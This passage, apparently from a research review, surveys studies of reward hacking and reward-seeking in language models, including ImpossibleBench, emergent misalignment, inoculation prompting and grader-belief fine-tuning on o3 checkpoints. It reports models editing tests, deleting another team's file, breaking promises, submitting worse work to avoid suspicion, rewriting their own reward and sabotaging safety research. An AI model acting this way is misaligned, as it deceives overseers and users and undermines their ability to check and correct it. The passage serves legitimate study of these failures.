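Experiments on code show more directly how a program's rewards affect a model. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026) built a task that a model can pass either by solving a mathematical problem or by tampering with the code that tests its answer. They can check the mathematics separately, so they know which passes are genuine. Models learned to tamper when as little as 1% of the examples in imitation training contained tampering. The behavior resurfaced in reinforcement learning, which made it more common and spread it to other kinds of task.

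The test results amplified a habit that came from elsewhere, which fits the rule that reward can only strengthen what a policy already does sometimes. The starting model and the verifier therefore both contributed to the behavior.

Developers meet the same problem in ordinary training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes agents that were supposed to repair bugs in software repositories but instead found the published fix, either left over in the environment or on the internet. The patch passed the tests, so the agents earned the reward without working out the repair. To stop the environments from rewarding this, the developers built a separate "hack agent" to search each one for leaks, closed the leaks it found, and ran it again until it could find no more.

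Capable models also cheat in ways that a simple habit of copying would not produce. The evaluation organization METR reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had replaced the function that tells the time to fool a scoring program.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this tendency with tests that a model can pass only by cheating. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the unit tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the written task. One version changes a single expected value, so that, for example, a function that should return 2 has to return 3. The other keeps the correct test and adds a second test that contradicts it. They told the models being tested to follow the written task and, if a test was wrong, to stop and explain the problem.

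GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the large, multi-file tasks whose tests contained a single wrong value, but on only 2.9% of the short, single-file problems with the same kind of error. Some models edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. Others recognized the test inputs, counted how often the tests had called a function, or returned an object that compared as equal to anything.

The cheating rate also depended heavily on the instructions and on whether the model had another way to finish. The table shows results for the version with contradictory tests.

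| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Single-file | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Multi-file | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Multi-file | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to hand the task to a human | Multi-file | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to hand the task to a human | Multi-file | o3 | 49% | 12% |

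GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1% when the user stated their wishes more clearly. A model that didn't care at all about those wishes would have had no reason to change. GPT-5 seems to have treated passing the tests as the goal unless something clearly overrode it. It may have mistakenly believed that users wanted this, like the model in Mallen and Shlegeris's example that thinks its developers like special-cased code. But that doesn't explain why GPT-5 still cheated on 54% of multi-file tasks under the strict instructions. In many of those cases, it seems to have been reluctant to finish without passing, since the rate fell to 9% once it had an approved way to give up. The same option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's cheating much less.

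### How often recent models cheat

The broadest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward hacking test covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

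*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, the four open-weight models in 16.6% to 44.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Small differences between models mean little, because the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. "Cheating" here covers more than fooling a test. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up disk space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

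Other evaluators also found cheating by earlier models in 2026. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had previously evaluated, according to the news site Forkast. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in cybersecurity tests, where a model has to find a hidden sequence of characters by hacking within set limits. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested went outside those limits at least sometimes. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives each model's rate over 475 runs, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7.

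A setup error made one AISI test impossible, and a model taking it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. When asked afterwards, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, though in some cases it included the question of whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took the action.

Serious cases seem to be less common in ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, analyzed 8,600 real coding sessions for the research group Transluce and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. One agent deleted a failing test it was supposed to convert, then said it had converted the tests.

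None of these numbers isolates the effect of programmatic checks, because the models were also trained on rewards from people and AI judges, and their developers have worked specifically to reduce cheating. AISI found no clear trend in cheating as capability increased and concluded that training techniques substantially affect how much a model cheats. That conclusion doesn't specify which techniques matter.

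Cheating and guessing look like separate habits that developers have dealt with separately. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's runs but guesses on 59% of the questions it can't answer correctly. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of their Gray Swan runs, yet two of them have the lowest guessing rates. These figures count against the idea that checkable rewards make models generally indifferent to everything unchecked, because then models that guess a lot should also cheat a lot.

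### From cheating on tests to wider misbehavior

In the examples so far, the unchecked behavior had some connection to the task. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a stranger result in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking*. They told a pretrained model how to cheat on tests, either through extra training documents or in its prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew could be exploited.

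The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also got worse on tests unrelated to passing unit tests. It reasoned about harmful goals, pretended to be aligned while planning otherwise, and cooperated with users with malicious aims. When it worked on the code of an AI safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time, even though nothing in the coding environments rewarded sabotage.

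Researchers call this kind of spread *emergent misalignment*. Unlike in the insecure-code experiments, the model here produced the bad behavior itself and a program rewarded it.

Later training on human preferences only partly solved the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that such training on chat-like prompts reduced misbehavior to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the misbehavior remained in tests where the model acted as an agent. A developer who tested only conversations would have missed it.

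The experiment shows that the spread can happen, but not how often it does. The researchers chose environments they knew were exploitable and told the model about the exploits, whereas a developer would normally try to find and fix such environments. In a September 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that a problem it calls biased reasoning has decreased across its production models. It suspects updated training environments are responsible.

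### Telling the model that hacking is acceptable

In the remedy that attracted the most attention, MacDiarmid and colleagues kept the tests unchanged but told the model in its training prompts that reward hacking was acceptable. The model still learned to hack, but its wider misbehavior fell by 75 to 90%. The method is called *inoculation prompting*, and Anthropic has begun using it in training Claude.

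This fits the persona account, since a helpful character would also hack with permission, so the act is no longer evidence of malice.

By the same reasoning, a ban that the tests don't enforce should be worse than no ban. In the earlier example of requests for code, there was an 83% probability that a program with an unrequested flaw came from the malicious character. If an explicit ban lowered the helpful character's rate of such flaws from one in 1,000 programs to one in 10,000 and the malicious character ignored it, that probability would rise to 98%. Developers who write "do not modify the tests" and then reward solutions that modify them may therefore be teaching the model to act like the malicious character.

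Permission to hack seems to matter most when the model gets it while hacking. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) instead tried changing the model's general view of hacking, using about 56,000 invented documents that presented hacking as compatible with aligned behavior. One described how AI safety researchers had learned to love finding exploits. The model then earned rewards for passing incorrect tests on 103 coding problems, which it could do only by stopping the program before the tests ran or hardcoding the expected outputs. The documents didn't prevent the wider misalignment.

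Inoculation is also a poor way to reduce hacking itself. In a coding experiment from *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained without protection hacked in 49.8% of cases when its prompt matched the one used in training. With inoculation, the rate ranged from 23.3% to 45.1% depending on the prompt, and it varied widely between runs.

### When the misbehavior comes back

A more serious limit is that inoculated models can still misbehave under a different system prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Without a system prompt, the model mostly behaved well. With a harmless prompt such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", it gave misaligned answers, although models trained on secure code didn't.

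Another experiment mixed 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner, with 3,000 ordinary examples. Models trained on this mix without inoculation called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same formatting as the 90 answers. After training with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most models rarely or never did so without a system prompt. Restoring the training prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back in some models.

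Other researchers have found similar triggers. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats the inoculation phrase as a trigger that developers need to remove, and tests further training on the model's own good answers with the phrase restored. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses an invented word in place of an ordinary instruction. Every related cue the researchers tried increased misalignment, and English synonyms or a prompt that negated the word often did too.

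These experiments mostly used imitation training. In Anthropic's method, the model learns from its own responses and reasons before it acts, and both features seem to weaken the triggers. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously false answers to trivia questions, the training prompt later produced misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training responses, but 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. In DeepSeek-V3.1, including reasoning in the training responses reduced the rate to 3.1%, from 18.4% in an earlier experiment without reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues did not test full reinforcement learning, so production models may not have triggers as strong as these.

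Mixing in ordinary training data can hide a problem, as inoculation can. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in standard tests, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% with just 20% insecure code. Exploitable environments are probably a small part of any developer's training, and their effects could also stay hidden until a prompt resembles them.

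### Indifference or a lesson about character

A model that had merely stopped caring about unchecked behavior would cheat on tests and perhaps do careless work elsewhere, but it would have no reason to sabotage a research project. Indifference also can't explain why a sentence in the prompt matters, since the tests and rewards were the same with and without it. The Anthropic results therefore favor the view that exploiting a gap in the checks teaches the model something about what kind of agent it is.

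The triggers make this less certain. If inoculation worked because the model understood that it had permission, a prompt with the opposite meaning shouldn't bring the misbehavior back. Perhaps the training prompt ties the bad behavior to a distinctive context, so less of it appears elsewhere. In that case, an irrelevant sentence should protect the model about as well as permission does, and it would be useful to compare the two. A third possibility is that the model learned to do whatever it expects to score well, as the late o3 checkpoints largely did, though it isn't obvious why such a model would expect sabotage to score well.

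An experiment without any training supports the same conclusion as the triggers. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding tasks to teams of agents that could see each other's submissions. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before any teammate had submitted anything. Of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents who had seen one cheated again, compared with 32% of agents who had seen only an empty record. Most agents also copied a cheat labeled as rejected, which is hard to explain if they were only inferring the rules, though copying an accepted cheat could be a reasonable inference. Seeing the cheat seems to have changed what they treated as normal.

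The answer may depend on which behavior goes unchecked. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that inoculation works less well when pretraining text links the behavior more strongly with bad character. Their results fit this suggestion, with the strongest triggers for the Hitler persona, weaker ones for insecure code and the weakest for false trivia answers. They think reward hacking is less inherently harmful than the Hitler persona or insecure code, which may be one reason inoculation worked so well for Anthropic.

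If they are right, a checker that overlooks mixed-language reasoning should teach a model nothing about its character, because text about villains doesn't describe them switching between English and Chinese. A checker that rewards a model for rewriting the tests after a user has told it not to would be more dangerous, even if both gaps look equally small to the developer who wrote the checks.

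## Tests of whether trained models act on what they believe the grader rewards

Many of the faults described so far could be either habits or deliberate attempts to satisfy a grader. Good behavior is just as ambiguous, because when the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that shares their aims acts the same as one that tries to satisfy the grader.

More varied training doesn't solve this problem, though it solved the one in CoinRun. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a model that predicts its grader correctly gets high reward on every new example, so training doesn't correct it. Researchers instead have to read the model's reasoning or change what it believes about the grader.

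### What models write about graders

Some models discuss graders in their written reasoning. In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, while stray metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones. A late checkpoint from o3's capabilities training reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. In another test, a model found a hidden grading script that checked for an irrelevant piece of string-handling code. The model then added that code to its solution.

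Højmark and colleagues picked these transcripts as illustrations, but the behavior was common in tests meant to provoke it. For both an early and a late checkpoint, 30 to 32% of transcripts contained reasoning about graders, and 39 to 42% contained actions aimed at satisfying a grader. When the checkpoints could run commands, they searched for material such as grading scripts or answer keys in roughly a quarter to a third of samples. This searching became more common later in training, while the other two rates barely changed.

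Anthropic has reported similar reasoning in two of its models. Early in training, Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted its output to match. A preview version of Claude Mythos gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Models can also represent a grader without mentioning it. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of a grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its training reward. But according to Anthropic's system card, the suppression mostly reduced habits of style and presentation, and the representation was less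 active in deployment than in training. Højmark and colleagues also distinguish noticing a grader from seeking its approval.

A model's written reasoning is also hard to connect to its final action. The o3 checkpoints often considered several theories of what a test was really about before they acted, and a reader could rarely tell which one determined the action. Researchers call reasoning about oversight outside the scenario *metagaming*. A model can metagame at length and then ignore the grader, or do what it believes the grader rewards without mentioning the grader in its reasoning.

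### Stating the grader's preference in the prompt

A more direct test changes the grader's stated preference and checks whether the model's behavior changes with it. Højmark and colleagues first made this change in the prompt. They asked for short Python functions that could build a list with either a one-line list comprehension or a longer for-loop. The prompt stated that the grader preferred one style and that another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, preferred the other. In a second version, they swapped the two preferences.

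Both o3 checkpoints shifted toward the grader's preference wherever the researchers put the statement, but neither checkpoint was consistently more reward-seeking. With the statement in the user's message, the early checkpoint favored the grader over users by 56 percentage points and the late one by 69. They favored the grader over OpenAI's leadership by 50 and 48 points, respectively. With the statement in the developer's instructions, the early checkpoint favored the grader more strongly in both comparisons.

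GPT-5.5 was even less consistent. With the statement in the user's message, it favored the grader by 19 and 40 points in the two comparisons. When the researchers added the line `meta_task.name='subtle_bug'`, which encourages a model to think about hidden tests, it went against the grader by 9 and 5 points. In one transcript it wrote, "maybe this is trap to see if model chooses grading over OpenAI?"

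Højmark and colleagues conclude that models recognize the stated conflict as a test and respond to what they think the tester wants. The late checkpoint also followed instructions less reliably in general, which would shrink its response to any stated preference. Both explanations are plausible, but the results would look much the same if the late checkpoint weren't more reward-seeking. The researchers find this last explanation less likely, partly because they expected reinforcement learning to increase reward-seeking. They were testing that expectation, so it is a weak reason to distrust the prompt-based results.

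### Changing the belief through fine-tuning

The researchers' main method, *contrastive synthetic document fine-tuning*, leaves the conflict out of the prompt. For the choice between comprehensions and loops, it works as follows:

1. The researchers describe a fictional world in which the grader prefers comprehensions and a rival authority prefers loops. The rival is LLM users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law.
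2. A language model expands each authority's preference into about 4,600 documents, such as style guides, news articles and meeting transcripts. In a transcript for another style choice, OpenAI's chief executive treats double quotation marks as a reflection of the company's core values.
3. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the tested model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
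4. They give both copies the same coding tasks, without mentioning anyone's preference, and count how often each copy uses comprehensions.

The documents describe what graders and their rivals like but never how AI models respond, because a model might imitate behavior it had read about. An earlier Anthropic experiment used documents that did describe model behavior, including a set that described Claude as driven to maximize reward. Such documents can test whether describing a model changes its behavior, but they can't show whether the model was already following its grader.

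The rival authority is necessary because models infer one authority's preferences from another's. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then fine-tuned it on documents about an EU regulation that favored comprehensions. The model reasoned that OpenAI's leadership must want to comply with EU law, and switched to comprehensions. Similarly, a model that aims only to help users might infer that users like whatever graders like.

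With a rival, the measure is

grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and the rival prefers loops) − (rate when the rival prefers them and the grader prefers loops).

A simple model shows what this measures. Suppose the log-odds of using a comprehension are b + g·G + d·D. Here b is the model's ordinary taste, and g and d are the pulls of the grader and the rival. G is 1 if the grader prefers comprehensions and −1 if it prefers loops, and D is the same for the rival. The first copy's log-odds are b + g − d and the second's are b − g + d, so

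gap in log-odds = 2(g − d).

The model's usual preference cancels out, as does any general increase in its use of comprehensions because they appear in so many documents. The gap depends only on how much more the grader influences the model than the rival does. A gap of zero could mean that the model ignores both or gives them equal weight.

Log-odds also make it easier to combine common and rare behaviors. A rise from 2% to 10% and a rise from 46% to 54% are both eight percentage points, but the first is a fivefold increase in a rare behavior. In log-odds, the first rise is about 1.7 and the second about 0.3.

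### How o3 changed during training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from the capabilities-focused o3 run. They tested three style choices with every pairing of the four authorities, and assigned the preferences both ways within each pair. This required 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint. They ran each model on 14 coding evaluations. Ten of these placed the code inside a dilemma, such as whether to disable a safety monitor, but the researchers scored only the style of the code.

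Averaged over all 14, the grader's influence on the model grew relative to that of each of the three rivals. The researchers put the probability of an increase between the earliest and latest checkpoints at essentially 100% in each case. The gaps between pairs of rivals changed comparatively little, so the model wasn't just becoming more responsive to everything in the documents.

The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on the promise-keeping task described earlier, but results were mixed on two other evaluations. In one of these, which combines coding with an ethical dilemma, the grader's influence relative to that of users probably fell. Nobody knows why the results differ between tasks.

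Part of the overall increase may come from the late checkpoint recalling the invented preferences more often while it worked. Every checkpoint could report them accurately when asked directly, but in the longest fifth of reasoning traces on the ten dilemma tasks, the early checkpoint mentioned them in about 1% and the late checkpoint in about 11%. The increase remained when the researchers counted only responses that recalled the preferences correctly, but very few of the early checkpoint's responses did.

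When models recalled a preference on the four ordinary coding evaluations, it was almost always the grader's. But a model that never thinks about what users want isn't exactly choosing the grader over them, and coding tasks might bring graders to mind more readily than users or executives. The researchers suggest a test, which they haven't run, that would compare the grader's preferences with Python's official style guide, which is even more closely tied to coding.

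### Honesty that depended on the grader

The promise-keeping task tested behavior that matters more than style. The model needed a restricted editing tool to finish its coding assignment, but to get the administrator rights that unlocked the tool, it had to promise a supervisor never to use the tool.

The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time with documents in which the grader rewarded completion and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and 9% of the time with those preferences swapped. The early checkpoint's rates were 40% and 24%, so the log-odds gap between the two conditions grew from about 0.7 to 4.2.

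Before any fine-tuning on documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at a rate close to 87%, so fine-tuning it on documents that described the grader as rewarding completion didn't make it more dishonest. Documents that described the grader as rewarding honesty made it far more honest, while documents that described OpenAI's leadership as demanding honesty apparently had almost no effect.

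Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint lie much less often than it did at the start. The researchers suspect that so much text about promises and honesty made honesty more salient, regardless of who demanded it. The difference between the two copies still shows which authority had more influence, but neither copy's rate of lying is an estimate of how often the original checkpoint would lie.

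In a second test, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. Beliefs about the grader again had a small effect on the early checkpoint and a large one on the late checkpoint. These results probably apply more to programmatic checks than to human ratings or AI judges, because the run focused on capabilities. But they come from a single run, which may also have used other graders.

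### Checks on models with known aims

To test whether the method identifies the right authority, the researchers used imitation to train three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the correct authority every time. For example, the model trained to please the grader favored the grader over users by 81 points.

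The model trained to please users still slightly favored the grader on the other three coding evaluations. The original gpt-oss-120b had favored the grader on all four, and training moved it toward users on each, so the method did detect the direction of the change. Højmark and colleagues blame this model's weak training rather than the method. This model was indeed the least successfully trained of the three, but a researcher could use the same excuse for almost any failed check of this kind.

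A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research had trained separately. Redwood rewarded them with unit tests alone, and both learned to cheat by editing the test files. The table shows, in percentage points, how strongly each model favored the grader's choice between comprehensions and loops on short Python tasks.

| Model | Grader against users | Average over three rivals |
|---|---|---|
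| gpt-oss-120b, original | 29 | 33 |
| gpt-oss-120b, trained to hack | 83 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5, original | 0 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5, trained to hack | 7 | 15 |

This is the clearest evidence that programmatic rewards can teach a model to follow its grader. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing tests wouldn't explain why the models also adopted the Python style a grader preferred. The effect was much weaker in Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Redwood had the impression that this model learned less from the hacking training. The documents may also have influenced it less because they described OpenAI's graders.

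The original gpt-oss-120b favored the grader by 33 points, even though it is a released model with safety training. Some of that preference could come from accidental differences between the documents about graders and those about their rivals. Such differences matter less when comparing two versions of a model fine-tuned on the same documents, so the rise from 33 to 86 points is more reliable than either number alone.

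*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026), a follow-up by the same team, proposes measuring the gap during training to find tasks in which the model thinks it is earning reward for something its developers don't want. The team expects inoculation prompting to slow the growth of reward-seeking on these tasks without stopping it. They think the prompt might speed up that growth if the model hadn't noticed any conflict between the reward and what its developers want. No published work has tested either prediction yet.

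### What a change in behavior leaves open

The method measures whether a model's beliefs about the grader affect its behavior, but not why the model cares about the grader. A *terminal* reward-seeker values approval for its own sake, while an *instrumental* one seeks approval to protect some other goal. Either would write comprehensions if it believed the grader rewarded them, so all the results fit either motive.

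The crude behavior of the o3 checkpoints, such as answering 4 to a request for an odd number, doesn't necessarily rule out a hidden long-term goal. A model with such a goal would presumably try not to reveal it, but these checkpoints had received no safety training, so they had little reason to think that open cheating would have bad consequences for them. A model might also judge, perhaps correctly, that developers wouldn't retrain it heavily over a small hack.

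The follow-up suggests a test that could distinguish the two motives. Researchers would change what the model believes about the grader's power over the model's long-term goals, rather than changing what the grader likes. An instrumental reward-seeker should stop seeking approval from a grader that can't affect those goals, while a terminal one should keep seeking it. The team thinks current reward-seeking is probably terminal, but hasn't run the test.

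Another problem is that the researchers draw conclusions about the original model from a fine-tuned copy, and the documents used for fine-tuning might change more than the intended belief. In a separate experiment, they tried to teach Kimi K2.5 that developers would remove its abilities if it scored too well on a benchmark, to see whether it would underperform on purpose. It sometimes underperformed, but its reasoning showed that it believed the removal had already happened and that it was no longer smart enough to do well. Without the written reasoning, this could easily have been mistaken for strategic underperformance.

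A model might also realize that the documents are fake. The researchers used AI graders to scan about 80,000 responses for such doubts, checked the flagged ones by hand, and found only one in which a model considered the possibility. More capable models may notice more often, or notice without saying so. A model could also show no gap because it didn't think of the documents during the task, especially if the task is long or difficult.

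### From flattery to changing the reward

Earlier experiments trained models to exploit rewards and observed how far the behavior spread. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained an assistant on a series of tasks with flawed rewards. It could earn reward at first by matching a user's political views, and in later tasks by altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. The researchers then gave the trained model access, for the first time, to the code that computed its reward.

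The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. In seven of those cases, it also changed the tests that might have revealed the edit. A comparison model without this training never tampered with its reward in 100,000 trials. Training the model to stop the milder forms of gaming made tampering rarer but didn't eliminate it.

The early tasks imitated rewards from people who like agreement, and the later ones resembled programmatic checks. The experiment shows that exploiting one kind of reward can make a model more likely to exploit another, as the grader-tracking view predicts. The persona account predicts this too, since a character that falsifies a checklist is also more likely to edit its own reward. Denison and colleagues didn't vary the model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded, so the results don't favor either explanation. The low rate of reward editing also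 makes it hard to argue that this 2024 model had a strong general drive for reward.

### A model taught to exploit reward models

A 2025 experiment at Anthropic comes closest to testing beliefs about human feedback. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues wrote documents about 52 invented biases in reward models, which developers use to imitate human preferences. One invented bias was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers trained a model on the documents, then taught it to exploit most of the biases, so that it would add chocolate even where it didn't belong.

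The model also exploited biases it had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting. Learning a separate habit for each trained bias, such as the one for chocolate, wouldn't produce this behavior. The model had apparently learned something more general, such as doing whatever it believes reward models like, and applied it to its other beliefs about them.

The researchers deliberately trained this tendency into the model, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary human feedback produces it. They built the model to test whether other people could discover its hidden aim, and three of four teams did. The fourth could only talk to the model and had no access to its internals or training data.

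### Human raters and AI judges

Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of a model trained mainly on human ratings or AI feedback. The released models that Højmark and colleagues tested were probably trained on a mixture of all three sources, and the team has not applied the method to sycophancy. Their coding tasks might miss reward-seeking that comes from human feedback. The team expects a chatbot trained on human preferences to be most aware of what earns reward in conversation, while a model trained on unit tests may be most aware of it when writing code.

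A test for human feedback would need to separate raters from users, who usually want similar things. One set of documents could describe paid raters who reward blunt corrections and users who prefer reassurance, and a second set could swap these preferences. If a flattering model became blunt only when it believed that raters rewarded bluntness, its flattery would look like an attempt to win raters' approval. If it followed the users' preference instead, it might be trying to please the person in the conversation. For a model trained with an AI judge, the documents could describe a judge whose rewards conflict with the written principle it is supposed to apply.

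## Comparisons that change the reward and hold the model fixed

The direct way to find out how a grader affects the values a model learns is to train copies of one base model that differ only in their grader. Researchers could choose tasks that people, AI judges and programs can all score, such as fixing a user's broken code and explaining the fix. They would reward one copy using human ratings, another using an AI judge with a rubric, and a third using a test suite. They would then run the same tests of flattery, guessing, cheating and honesty on every copy, including tests that vary the information a copy has about its grader.

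The experiment would need controls. Training several copies with each grader would show how much they differ by chance. The researchers should also compare copies that have moved equally far from the base model, since otherwise the copy optimized hardest would look the most changed, whatever its grader. A copy trained on random rewards would show what training does when the reward doesn't depend on the model's output. Repeating the experiment with a second base model would show whether the base matters more than the grader.

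No published study seems to do all this. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes a 2024 comparison of human and AI feedback. People had no significant preference between the resulting models' summaries or helpful dialogue, but rated the model trained on AI feedback as more harmless. Those ratings measure how good the answers looked, which is a poor guide to the models' values. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trains the same Gemini model on the same mathematics problems, with rewards from either a weaker AI judge or an answer key. It studies reward hacking and has no human raters.

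### Five reward runs from one base

The closest comparison uses OLMo 3, a model with openly published training data. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes five separate runs that applied reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained network, on mathematics, code, precise instructions, general chat, and a mix of these. It describes the rewards in all five as verifiable. But a program can rarely check a chat response, so an AI judge probably graded at least some of the chat data.

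Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested the five resulting models in the same way for yielding to users. Each item was a short confession, such as one from someone who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers wrote the model's first verdict themselves ("wrong" or "acceptable") and had the user push back. They then measured how much more often the model dropped the verdict after pushback than after a neutral remark. The results across 240 confessions show where each model yields.

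They next ask how well the base model's map predicts the trained model's map, beyond what the base model's responses without pressure already predict:

I = 1 − (squared error with the base's map included) / (squared error without it).

A value of 0 means the base model's map adds nothing, and 1 means it predicts the trained model's map perfectly. The table gives results for the conversation presented as a plain transcript and in the model's own chat format. The last two rows are released OLMo 3 models, which also went through instruction tuning and preference training.

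| Model | Plain transcript | Chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Code only | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| General chat only | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| Mix | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Precise instructions only | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| OLMo 3 Instruct | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| OLMo 3 Think | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The type of grader doesn't explain these differences well. Programs can check both mathematics answers and precise instructions, such as a word limit, yet the mathematics run left the map nearly intact and the instructions run changed much of it. Perhaps practice in doing exactly what users ask also affects how a model responds when they disagree. But the runs changed the tasks along with the rewards, and some may have changed the model more than others, so they can't isolate the grader's effect.

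The base model explains a lot only when reward training follows pretraining directly. After instruction tuning and preference training, where the base model yields to a user's opinion predicts almost nothing about where the final model will, and models from the same base can yield in very different cases. Hermes 3 and Meta's own assistant both come from Llama 3.1 8B. When the user gave a contrary opinion on the peanut confession, the chance of dropping the verdict rose from 12% to 94% for Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% for Meta's assistant.

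### Informing people and being kind to them

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* compares base models and feedback more systematically, for one pair of values. It uses a politeness test from psychology in which someone who has baked a cake asks an expert how it tasted. The prompt gives the expert's real opinion, from one to five stars, and the language model picks what the expert would say from eight options, such as "not amazing".

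To turn these choices into values, the researchers fit a model of a speaker who weighs three goals:

P(u) ∝ exp(α · [w_inf · U_inf(u) + w_soc · U_soc(u) + w_pre · U_pre(u)]).

Here u is a possible remark, and α is how consistently the speaker picks the best one. U_inf is the logarithm of the probability that a listener would infer the true rating, so it rewards informative remarks. U_soc is the average rating the listener would infer, so it rewards kind ones. U_pre rewards remarks that make the speaker seem to balance the two goals at a particular φ, where φ = 1 is purely informative and φ = 0 is purely kind.

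Suppose the cake deserves one star. A listener who hears "terrible" gives one star an 80% probability and expects 1.3 stars on average. For "not amazing", the figures are 30% and 2.2 stars. "Terrible" therefore scores log(0.8 / 0.3), or about 0.98, higher on informing and 0.9 lower on kindness. If we ignore appearances, the speaker should say "terrible" only if w_inf is more than about 0.92 times w_soc. Many such choices, across different ratings, reveal the weights.

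The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in all eight combinations of model, dataset and method. The datasets were human comparisons from Anthropic and UltraFeedback, which is synthetic, and the methods were DPO and PPO (a standard reinforcement learning algorithm). Qwen put more weight than Llama on informing, whichever dataset and method were used. Training on UltraFeedback raised the weight on informing in both models, while the human comparisons led to more weight on kindness. The feedback shifted each model's values but didn't make the two models converge, and the largest shifts came in the first quarter of training. The researchers conclude that the base model may matter more than the feedback or the method.

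The researchers deliberately picked datasets with different aims. The human comparisons emphasize harmlessness, while UltraFeedback emphasizes truthfulness and following instructions. The feedback effect may therefore have little to do with who did the rating, even though its direction is what we would expect if human raters reward pleasantness.

The conclusion about base models is also weaker than it sounds. Developers had already post-trained both "base" models, so the difference between them may partly come from earlier rewards. All the PPO runs also used the same reward model, which had learned from both datasets, so the reward hardly varied in half of the experiment. In those runs, φ ended near 0.7 for all four combinations of model and data. With DPO, φ approached 1 for Qwen but stayed more balanced for Llama. On this one measure, the starting model mattered least in the PPO runs, which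 shared a reward model, though Qwen still put more weight on informing.

### Which stage moves values most

Other researchers follow a single model through training and measure its values at each stage. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 and Qwen3 models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each response as supporting, neutral or opposed.

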